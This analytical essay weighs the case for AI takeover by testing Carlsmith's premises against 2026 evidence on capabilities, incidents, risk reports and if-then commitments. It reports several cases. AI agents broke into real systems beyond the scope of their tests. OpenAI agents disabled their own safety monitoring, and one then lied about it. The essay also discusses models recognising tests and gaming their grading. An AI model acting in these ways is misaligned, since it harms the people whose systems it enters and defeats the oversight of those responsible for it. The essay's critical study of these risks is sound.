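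The charge about equal probability seems unfair. Someone could find both assumptions unwarranted and still give human-level AI by 2050 a one in ten chance, which would be enough to justify considering it. But the passage has a gap that Nordmann doesn't mention. The opposite of "never, or in thousands of years" is "sooner than that", which includes the year 2400. The first premise therefore gives us no reason to expect intelligent machines within 50 years, and the second is only an assertion that they could well arrive. The argument would read just as well with "molecular manufacturing" in place of "artificial intelligence".

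Nordmann was right that Bostrom's passage offered no evidence, and later events can't improve its argument. A dream that a house will burn down is a bad reason to expect a fire, even if the house does burn down. But Nordmann also called the technology incredible, and that judgment has not held up. The information he wanted Bostrom to look for now exists, and much of it supports Bostrom's conclusion. That conclusion was only about intelligent machines, however, and takeover requires much more.

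### Carlsmith's premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out the case for takeover in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which he made public in 2021. He was concerned with AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power would gain them. He estimated the probability of each premise by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

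| Premise | Carlsmith's probability in 2021 |
|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. Keeping such systems to their makers' intentions is much harder than building ones that only look safe enough to use | 40% |
| 4. Some of the faulty systems seek power over people, with serious effects | 65% |
| 5. They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% |
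| 6. This is a catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%. A year later Carlsmith raised the overall figure to more than 10%. The sixth premise is a value judgment, and takeover could happen even if it were false. The fifth premise claims both that the systems succeed and that nobody can undo the result, and these two claims need separate evidence.

These probabilities are one person's guesses, but we can use them to see how evidence for the early premises affects the conclusion. If we became certain of the first two premises and left the rest unchanged, the total would rise from 5% to about 10%. If we became certain of the first four, it would rise to 38%. Someone could therefore accept all the evidence that AI systems are capable and sometimes seek power, and still think a takeover is less likely than not.

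The premises affect one another. If capable systems arrive sooner than expected, their makers have less time to learn how to control them, so evidence for the first premise may also make the third more probable. But that inference requires an argument about how quickly safety research can progress, not just a measurement of capability.

### Whether people are building capable agents

This step has the best evidence because people can test the systems directly. In a June 2026 progress report, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, described tests in which AI agents had to recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could complete some of these tasks that would take people weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were also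 reporting that the capabilities most relevant to AI research had become harder to measure. One reason is that models become too capable for the tests. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of automated research no longer separate one model from the next.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on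 how one analyses the tests, and is 1.4 times if one includes other companies' models.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling of annual capability growth would imply. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability grows because companies train it with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each had been contributing one unit of growth a year. If total growth doubled from two units to four while computing power grew no faster than before, better methods would have to contribute three units, so methods would have to improve three times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that they would have to improve two to three times as fast.

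Researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, and computing power for experiments stays the same, progress rises with the square root of labour. Doubling progress then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so Cotra's rough guess is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve.

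The two figures agree surprisingly well, but that shouldn't reassure us much, because the first depends on a very simple model of research and the second on people's impressions of their own productivity. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's reliance on a small staff survey, partly because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

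METR found Anthropic's August report too optimistic about automated research as well. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

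All this strongly supports Carlsmith's first two premises. A company whose models speed up its own research has an obvious incentive to build better ones. But most of the public evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which politics and war lack. An AI system that writes excellent software may be much worse at outmanoeuvring a government.

### Whether the agents act against their makers' wishes

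There are now real incidents relevant to this step, though some are stronger evidence than others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet. A model that believes it is in an exercise may break into a system because someone asked it to, so these cases are poor evidence that it would knowingly defy anyone.

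The incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is harder to explain in this way. The testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 attempts, and that its actions affected real people and organisations. The testers had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic includes in its generally released models, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

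*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving by mid-October. Two later cases are closer to what Carlsmith had in mind. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. By then, METR's president had already testified to the US Senate about an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, and about patterns across the industry (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

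None of this shows that an AI system wants power for its own sake, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't require that, because access, money and freedom from supervision are useful for almost any goal. An agent that exceeds its permissions to finish a task is a small example of the behaviour he predicted. But it could have no lasting aim of its own, and it might stop once the task was over. To support the fourth premise fully, we would want to see agents acquire power that they could use well beyond the task, and try to keep it.

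The frequency of such behaviour is also easy to misjudge. After finding the fourth of its incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. These figures don't imply a rate of four in 481 million, because in most of those transcripts the model probably had no opportunity to break into anything. The search also couldn't show what a model would do if it had the opportunity.

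Companies therefore have to argue about tendencies they haven't observed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the case that its models are safe into numbered claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned (pursuing goals its makers didn't intend) in all its behaviour without the company knowing. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It rated the overall risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in its previous report.

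METR's evaluators also reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto its publication, though the company removed nothing. The evaluators were judging an argument, as Nordmann was when he read Bostrom, but unlike him they thought the conclusion was probably true.

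### Whether they could succeed and stay in control

Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. This is evidence against a takeover by the models of July 2026, but it will weaken as models improve, and METR's other work suggests they are improving quickly.

Researchers can study some of the stages between a misbehaving agent and a takeover. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of the risk that agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without authorisation. To take over, such an agent would still have to avoid detection, obtain computers and money, and defeat people trying to stop it. Anthropic considers it likely that catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it knows about would be prevented,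 but only "somewhat likely" if a model were misaligned in everything it does and nobody had noticed.

One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company didn't discover it until August. The delay is worrying, but going unnoticed is much easier than staying in control once people have noticed. Nobody has seen an AI system keep control of anything important against a determined effort to take it back.

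The claim that people could never recover control has the least evidence behind it. Its supporters can point out that software can copy itself to many computers, and that people who depend on AI for communications and defence might find it hard to organise without it. But computers need electricity, spare parts and repairs, which people still provide. Robots may eventually do that work, but then the argument also depends on a forecast about robots. A takeover would also have to survive every later attempt to reverse it, including attempts by people using other AI systems. A break-in during a security test, however alarming, does not show that people could never recover control.

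### What the experts disagree about

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). He fears that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, so they learn to game the grading. This is a reason to believe Carlsmith's third and fourth premises, but we would need more evidence to know whether a model that games its grading could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

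Ege Erdil expects progress to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. These forecasts are about capability, so they don't directly contradict Christiano on whether powerful systems would seek control, but they make a takeover within three years look much less likely. Still, a 20% chance is much too high for an intelligence explosion to count as the kind of incredible future that Nordmann thought ethicists should ignore.

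Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree more deeply. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they called catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discussed. They call a risk speculative if it may turn out to be zero once we know more. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, and further observations ruled out the collision. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to try AI systems in minor roles before trusting them with important decisions, which would expose dangerous faults early.

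Their essay appeared before the incidents of 2026. In those incidents, people did find faults while testing, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted, but OpenAI's agents weakened monitoring inside OpenAI itself, where staff had already given them real work. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that technologies take decades to spread through the economy also applies poorly to AI companies, which can use a new model as soon as they have trained it. The argument is still a good reason to doubt that AI will soon run power stations and armies, which a takeover might depend on.

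### Applying the critics' tests

Highly capable AI easily passes Nordmann's test of whether a vision underwrites funded research, since companies raise money by promising it. Takeover would be an unintended side effect, so his comparison with global warming is more useful for that part of the scenario. Scientists could derive global warming from physical models, but they have no comparable model showing that today's AI systems would lead to AI permanently controlling humanity.

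Nordmann's objection to extrapolating exponential trends applies to some recent commentary. Cotra points out that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) draws a similar conclusion about self-improving AI in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could meet a bottleneck. METR found no obvious bottleneck, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. A year of faster progress at one company is a real trend, which is more than Nordmann's opponents usually had, but it is a short period from which to predict a transformation of the world.

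The mechanisms proposed for AI takeover are much better specified than those of grey goo were. Engineers can explain how training might reward a model for gaming its tests, look for the result in existing systems, and identify the safeguards an agent would have to get past inside a company. Accounts of takeover are vague about how a system would then turn access to computers into power over people. The early steps are therefore no longer a mere possibility, but the last ones still rest mostly on argument.

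Evidence about the pace of AI progress could clearly count against the scenario. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's measurements might have confirmed this. It is harder to say whether evidence about misalignment could count against the scenario. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent. There are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and when a model does well on behavioural tests, it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught it to game them.

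Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would seek power if it could. Suppose also that such a model would misbehave in a test only 20% of the time, because it usually recognises tests, while a harmless model would misbehave 1% of the time by accident. If the model misbehaves, the probability that it would seek power rises from 10% to 69%. If it behaves well, the probability falls only to about 8%. Good behaviour is evidence against the scenario, but it is too weak to give someone who was worried before the test much reason to stop worrying. Repeating the test would hardly help if the model recognised it every time.

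A critic may reasonably complain that this makes the fear of takeover very hard to dislodge. The remedy is to find tests that a dangerous model would be less likely to recognise. If a dangerous model misbehaved in such a test 90% of the time, a clean result would reduce the probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 1%. Outsiders would also need to see the results. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's research, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other researchers can't check which is right.

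## What the defences permit in the study of AI takeover

Researchers can now test the early steps of a takeover, while the claim that people could never recover control still rests mostly on argument. Whether that is enough depends on what someone wants to do about it. A philosopher who spends an afternoon imagining an AI government costs nobody else anything, but a legislature that bans AI research may delay the cure for somebody's illness. At least four activities need justifying, and each needs more support than the one above it in this table:

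| Activity | What we lose if takeover could never have happened | What its supporters have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking about takeover | A little time | The scenario can teach us something |
| Funding its study | The research that the money would otherwise have paid for | Researchers could learn something worth more than the alternative |
| Recommending safeguards | Companies' effort and perhaps some useful products | Harm could come about in a credible way, and the safeguard would make it less likely |
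| Restricting research | Medicines and other benefits that come late or never | The danger outweighs those benefits, and the restriction would reduce it |

People who argue about whether to take the scenario seriously often don't say which of these they mean. Someone can consistently support the first three and oppose the last.

### What human control is worth

Carlsmith gave a 95% probability to the premise that a permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe. That is largely a judgment about values, so we can examine it with an imagined case. Suppose an AI system governs the world well. It cures diseases, keeps the peace and lets people choose their own work and friends, but nobody can ever remove it or change its aims. People in this case lose only control, so we can consider what control is worth by itself, which is hard to judge in the many takeover stories that involve mass death.

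*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar outcome, in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose their influence over the direction of civilisation. On this account, people keep that influence as long as they can challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. Handing a task to a machine does not count as a loss of influence if people can take the task back.

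We can test this by changing the case. Suppose the AI ruler would step down if a majority voted against it, but the majority never does. Daily life would be the same as in the original case. If someone finds this version much less objectionable, they care about being able to correct a ruler, even one who needs no correcting. We could also replace the AI with an equally kind human dynasty that nobody can remove. Someone who objects just as strongly to the dynasty is worried about unaccountable power, as Sparrow was about the God Machine, and not about machines in particular.

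*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a more personal loss, in which people become "happy slaves" who let a very intelligent system decide what they eat, whom they date and how they vote, and their lives lose all coherent meaning. The last claim is doubtful, since many monks and nuns promise obedience and find their lives full of meaning. The example also combines losing control over one's own life with losing a share in controlling society, whereas the benevolent ruler takes away only the share in controlling society.

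Whether the ruler's subjects are worse off depends on what makes a life go well. If only pleasure and pain matter, contented subjects are no worse off. But *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that some theories make autonomy part of welfare, including those that judge how well off people are by the options they can actually use. On these theories, even contented subjects have lost something. A few people deny that human control is worth keeping at all. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of reasons for dismissing the danger, includes the view that it would be good for more advanced sentient beings to replace us. If the replacements felt nothing, there would be much less to welcome, so supporters of this view would need to know a good deal about machine consciousness before they could welcome an actual takeover.

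In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lazar argues that a superintelligent system could be safe and do what its makers intended, and still be disastrous for democracy because it relieved the public of control over its collective life. People who relied on it might also lose the ability to solve problems themselves. On this view, a company that promises "aligned" superintelligence still has to explain how voters would control it.

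We can reach these conclusions without knowing how likely takeover is. They depend on the premise that our reactions to an imagined ruler reveal what we value. Wittgenstein and Quine gave reasons to doubt this premise, and their doubts apply here because nobody has ever lived under a ruler that makes no mistakes. As with the God Machine, a favourable reaction to an infallible ruler is no reason to hand power to a real one. A company also can't work out from an unfavourable reaction which safeguard to install, because that depends on what its systems can do. Value clarification justifies thinking about takeover and perhaps paying a few philosophers to do it, but it can't justify safeguards or restrictions without evidence from elsewhere.

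### Lazar on transformative AI

A large research programme needs some prospect of learning about the future we may actually get. Lazar considers whether ethicists can learn about transformative AI, which he defines as AI that rapidly changes nearly every part of society and has capabilities whose effects are hard to anticipate. He considers the work both feasible and urgent if such AI develops out of systems much like today's and society still broadly resembles ours when it arrives. If neither condition holds, he considers the work neither feasible nor urgent.

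Lazar answers yes to both. Writing in 2025, he saw a real prospect of transformative AI within a decade. He expected it to resemble existing systems at least as much as DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 resembles OpenAI's early language model GPT-2. Today's leading companies will most likely build it, so people can try to influence its design now.

Someone who studied GPT-2 closely would have learned little about how a model behaves when it reasons at length or works unsupervised, which is the behaviour that matters most to an ethicist, even though R1 shares GPT-2's basic architecture. Lazar's question about the world also concerns the moment when transformative AI arrives, whereas a takeover would come later, perhaps after AI had already changed a great deal. His answers therefore give better support to studying how agents might evade supervision inside a company than to studying how they might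 keep control for ever. Even if the answers were no, the work could still be urgent, because a danger from an unfamiliar kind of system might be both serious and very hard to study.

He describes three methods for this work. In the most cautious, the ethicist takes a vision that somebody else is promoting and criticises it on its own terms, as Lazar does when he asks how the public would control a promised superintelligence. This is close to the vision assessment that Nordmann recommended, and it doesn't require the ethicist to make a forecast.

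A bolder method is to ask which assumptions behind our institutions would fail. Moral and political theories usually assume that people have roughly equal abilities and depend on one another. Software agents might copy or merge themselves, and it is hard to see how "one person, one vote" would apply to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the state. Governments have had to listen to their people partly because they depended on them, and a government that relied on AI for its wealth and administration might stop listening. People could then lose control of the state without any AI system seizing it.

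The most ambitious method is to work out an ethics or a political theory for the transformed society. Lazar thinks this is risky, but he finds tracing how AI would change our present society, stage by stage, more justifiable than simply imagining life ten years after AI arrives. Accounts of takeover need this kind of work most for their last steps.

Lazar also criticises much of the theory of existential risk from AI for technological determinism, the belief that we can predict a technology's overall effects from its internal properties. Some theorists think superintelligent AI will end human life whatever the world is like when it arrives, unless someone makes a profound discovery first. The criticism is fair when writers have forgotten about governments, rival companies and defences. But ignoring these things isn't always a mistake. We can predict that a large asteroid would destroy a city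 without knowing the city's laws. These theorists believe superintelligence would overpower us just as easily, and they need to show that its advantage over us would be that large.

### Popular arguments against existential risk

Other critics think takeover doesn't deserve the attention at all. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs three arguments that often appear in the press.

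According to the distraction argument, talk of existential risk increases investment and hype, helps executives dominate policy debates, and shifts the attention of companies and politicians from present harms to the future. For each supposed effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. For example, investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. They find the argument largely unsupported, as the survey experiments on public concern also suggest, though they accept that some trade-offs may exist. Some of their evidence is thin. They point out that California's governor signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, but this shows only that one politician was not distracted.

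The argument from human frailty is a version of the complaint about opportunity cost. In a slightly shortened form, it goes like this:

Premise 1: AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human failings, such as recklessness, malice or poor judgment.

Premise 2: If so, we can reduce the threat by reducing those failings.

Premise 3: We already have other reasons to reduce them.

Conclusion: There is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios of AI takeover.

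Swoboda and colleagues argue that the first premise risks being either false or trivial. Several groups of researchers, each behaving sensibly, might produce discoveries that are dangerous in combination. A defender of the premise could call their lack of coordination a failing too, but by that standard every harm from technology comes from human failings, and the premise is trivial. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that the conclusion follows, because we may have to study takeover to find out which failings matter.

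The argument seems right for measures such as good computer security, which keeps out thieves whether or not AI ever turns against anyone. But a team that thinks only about human intruders may give an AI agent permission to change the software that monitors it. The team is much more likely to notice this mistake if it has considered what an agent might do with that permission.

The last argument is that people will have many chances to stop a superintelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised against building an all-powerful doomsday computer. Blake Richards and co-authors wrote that AI would need people to supply its energy and chips until the whole economy was automated. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice the threat and turn the computers off. He later said that AI poses an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.

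Swoboda and colleagues reply that these checkpoints would be of little use once a superintelligence existed, because it could manipulate people, break into military networks and hide copies of itself. They derive these abilities largely from the definition of superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain, including persuasion and planning. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to outwit such a system, but it does not establish how suddenly one would appear. If weaker systems come first, people may be able to use the checkpoints on those.

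They think stopping before anyone builds a superintelligence is more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger in time and agree to act. None of the leading companies joined the six-month pause that the 2023 open letter called for. People may therefore have an opportunity to intervene without being able to take it, and the argument doesn't explain how they would. But anyone who relies on checkpoints has a good reason to fund research on how to recognise them. Together with the incidents and measurements of 2026, this makes a reasonable case for funding the study of takeover, at least where researchers have something to test.

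### If-then commitments

Takeover looks like the ideal case for acting before a design is fixed, because by definition nobody could reverse it afterwards. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only before AI starts to advance extremely fast.

But the great harm of acting too late shows only that a safeguard would be valuable if it worked. The defence also assumes that people can identify the problem now and that their remedy will still work on later systems. Nordmann would doubt the first assumption. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, doubt the second, even though they are extremely worried about takeover. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of their work, explains that they expect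 safety methods tested on weaker AI to fail on the first AI that could kill everyone.

If-then commitments let companies prepare for a danger without settling when it will come. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. His main example is a model that can guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The tripwire might be that, with the model's help, someone with a degree, six months and about $50,000 would have more than a 10% chance of success. The company could then release the model only if determined users reliably failed to get the advice, and store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

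Someone who expects this capability next year and someone who expects it never can both accept the commitment, because the sceptic expects it to require little beyond some testing. The commitment also keeps the "if" that Nordmann accused speculative ethicists of dropping, and assigns someone to check whether the condition holds. Testers cannot ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they use easier tasks, such as questions about biology, and infer that a model which does badly is far from the tripwire. Because these tests are imperfect, Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer, so that the safeguards apply once the capability seems near.

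Commitments about takeover are harder to write because a power-seeking model might conceal its capabilities. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) nevertheless proposes six capabilities that might deserve advance preparation. He also says that the approach suits a few distinct catastrophes better than dangers that build up through many small incidents, so it would be a poor defence against a gradual loss of influence.

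Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) addresses hidden capabilities by asking for more proof as the danger grows. One of its thresholds covers AI systems with enough access and independence that they could plausibly commit sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe. The policy recommends that the developer of such systems make a strong argument that this won't happen. While the risk is only plausible, the argument can be simple and rely on what the systems cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably need evidence from monitoring and tests for deceptive tendencies.

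This is a sensible use of precaution. A credible mechanism justifies requiring the developer to explain itself, but not stopping the research. The argument depends on the mechanism being credible, and the incidents of 2026 support that premise. Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, might still think companies should spend the effort on something else.

The promised response has become weaker. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a threshold only with the required safeguards, and Williams and Freund recall in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had also committed to pausing. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from more demanding measures that it recommends to the whole industry but won't adopt alone. Anthropic reasons that if careful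 developers pause and others don't, the least careful will set the pace. Karnofsky had already suggested escape clauses to deal with the same problem. The worry is reasonable, but a company that will act only if its competitors do gives the public much less protection.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that companies should pause now. In 2020, someone might have promised to pause if an AI system behaved deceptively or pretended to share its makers' goals, and models have since done these things or come close. This is a useful warning against loosening a commitment every time a model meets its conditions. But people have also learned since 2020 that a model can deceive its testers without being able to do much harm, and they should be able to revise a commitment when they learn something. A company could make its revisions more trustworthy by publishing them, with reasons, before it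 tests the next model.

### Anthropic's expected threshold

Anthropic has already had to decide whether one of its conditions holds. Its policy includes a threshold for automated research, which the company can meet in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" that AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, provided automation plausibly explains a large part of the difference. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

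*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares what the company told investors in three successive filings. On October 26 it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and said that the decision did not rest on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. These last two statements are compatible because one concerns where the research is going and the other a single model.

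The company is acting on something that hasn't happened, so Nordmann might suspect a foreshortened conditional, but the company had better grounds than a bare possibility. METR calculated from the company's unpublished figures that progress had already accelerated by a factor of 1.97, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July.

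A company that waits to observe a doubling will also act late. Suppose it needs three months to confirm the change and six more to prepare its safeguards. By then AI will have advanced as far as it used to in 18 months. If the company acts on a forecast that turns out to be wrong, it will have kept more detailed records and done more security research than it needed. The expectation therefore seems a prudent reason to start such work, and it serves the same purpose as Karnofsky's buffer.

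It is a much weaker basis for anyone else's beliefs. The filing doesn't specify which future models the company means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR could not publish the company's forecasts. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to sound confident. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz describes AI that improves itself as the core of the company's business plan. The company's announcement is therefore partly a warning and partly a promise to investors. Readers who take it as proof that AI is already improving itself beyond human control would themselves be foreshortening the conditional. The threshold measures the pace of research, not whether the resulting systems would seek power or be able to keep it.

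It is also unclear what will change. The policy includes plans to record all critical AI development and have AI search the records for threats, including threats from AI systems. After meeting the threshold, the company said it was evaluating the implications. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the industry to improve its models more slowly (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Mowshowitz understands the company to mean that it won't slow down alone. Anthropic could at least let others judge its foresight by giving METR a dated forecast to publish once competitors could no longer learn anything from it.

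### Yudkowsky and Soares's case for stopping

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down any work that could lead to superintelligence. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on earth will die. The "if" in their title is deliberate, so we can ask separately whether they give good reasons to expect superintelligence and whether it would kill us.

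They do argue that superintelligence is coming, for three reasons that Kraus recounts: companies are trying to build it, AI could automate AI research, and the laws of physics allow it. The first two reasons are stronger now than when the book appeared. The third infers technical possibility from physical possibility, a step Nordmann warned against. They support it by citing aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, a list of successes like Lin and Allhoff's.

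They decline to say when it will happen. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the book's website, they compare their position with that of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but couldn't have said that the first would be ready in six years. That is a fair defence of an undated warning. But Yudkowsky also told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. If Yudkowsky meant superintelligence, this is an almost unconditional prediction that someone will build it. Even if superintelligence were certain to kill Roose, the chance that someone builds it during his lifetime would have to be at least 99.5%. That leaves at most a 0.5% chance that technical obstacles, or the treaty Yudkowsky himself proposes, will prevent it in that time.

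Yudkowsky and Soares argue in several steps that superintelligence would kill us. Engineers train AI by adjusting billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. Training a system to succeed makes it act as though it wants things, and what it wants may differ from what its trainers intended. Evolution, for example, gave people a taste for sugar that led them to energy-rich food, but they went on to invent sucralose, a sweetener with no energy in it. A superintelligence with strange aims would use the resources we need for its own purposes, and we would lose any conflict with it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that Yudkowsky and Soares consider the details a "hard call" and the outcome an "easy call", just as we can't predict a strong chess program's moves but know that it will beat us.

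The sucralose example makes it plausible that training could produce aims nobody intended, and the misbehaviour of real models supports this. Kraus objects that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, check the results and make changes. The chess comparison is less convincing. Chess players start with equal forces and can't switch each other off, whereas in a conflict with AI, people would start out in control of the computers and the power stations. The book includes a story in which an AI system called Sable overcomes such obstacles, but the people in the story hardly defend themselves. Sable's makers do no real safety testing, even though it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem. When AI did help prove the hypothesis, in November 2026, outside evaluators were already examining leading companies' models, however imperfectly.

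Yudkowsky and Soares therefore argue for both halves of their claim, but they show only that the disaster is credible, not that it is certain. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, calls trying to build superintelligence ludicrously dangerous, but complains that their book barely defends two of its assumptions: that nobody could soon build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals of its own, and that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, also finds that the book leaves premises unexplained, and Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that the book offers thought experiments where it needs evidence.

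Governments might be right to act without certainty. According to The Argument, Yudkowsky's view is like grounding an aeroplane that has an even chance of crashing, and only then asking engineers to check whether the problem is real. Grounding the aeroplane is obviously right, partly because the passengers can take another one. A ban on AI research would do more harm. Suppose takeover has a 5% chance of happening and would kill all 8 billion people, which makes 400 million expected deaths. Suppose also that advanced AI could prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, and that a ban would delay this by ten years. The ban would then result in 60 million deaths that AI could have prevented, so it would have to remove more than 15% of the takeover risk to prevent more deaths than it caused.

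These figures are illustrative, but they show that a large danger isn't enough to justify a ban. The precautionary case holds only if restricting research would make us safer. A treaty that every country obeyed might remove far more than 15% of the risk. If only the most careful countries obeyed it, it might remove very little, or even increase the danger by leaving the research to less careful ones.

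*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals for international agreements and recommends a treaty that would restrict research only under certain conditions. In the version described in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, the restrictions would apply once testers found specified dangerous capabilities. Governments could sign it with less evidence than an immediate ban requires, because the largest burdens would come only if the danger did. The obvious objection is that countries would race until they were close to danger and hope to stop in time. Faster progress makes this more worrying, since less time would pass between a failed test and a system that nobody could stop.

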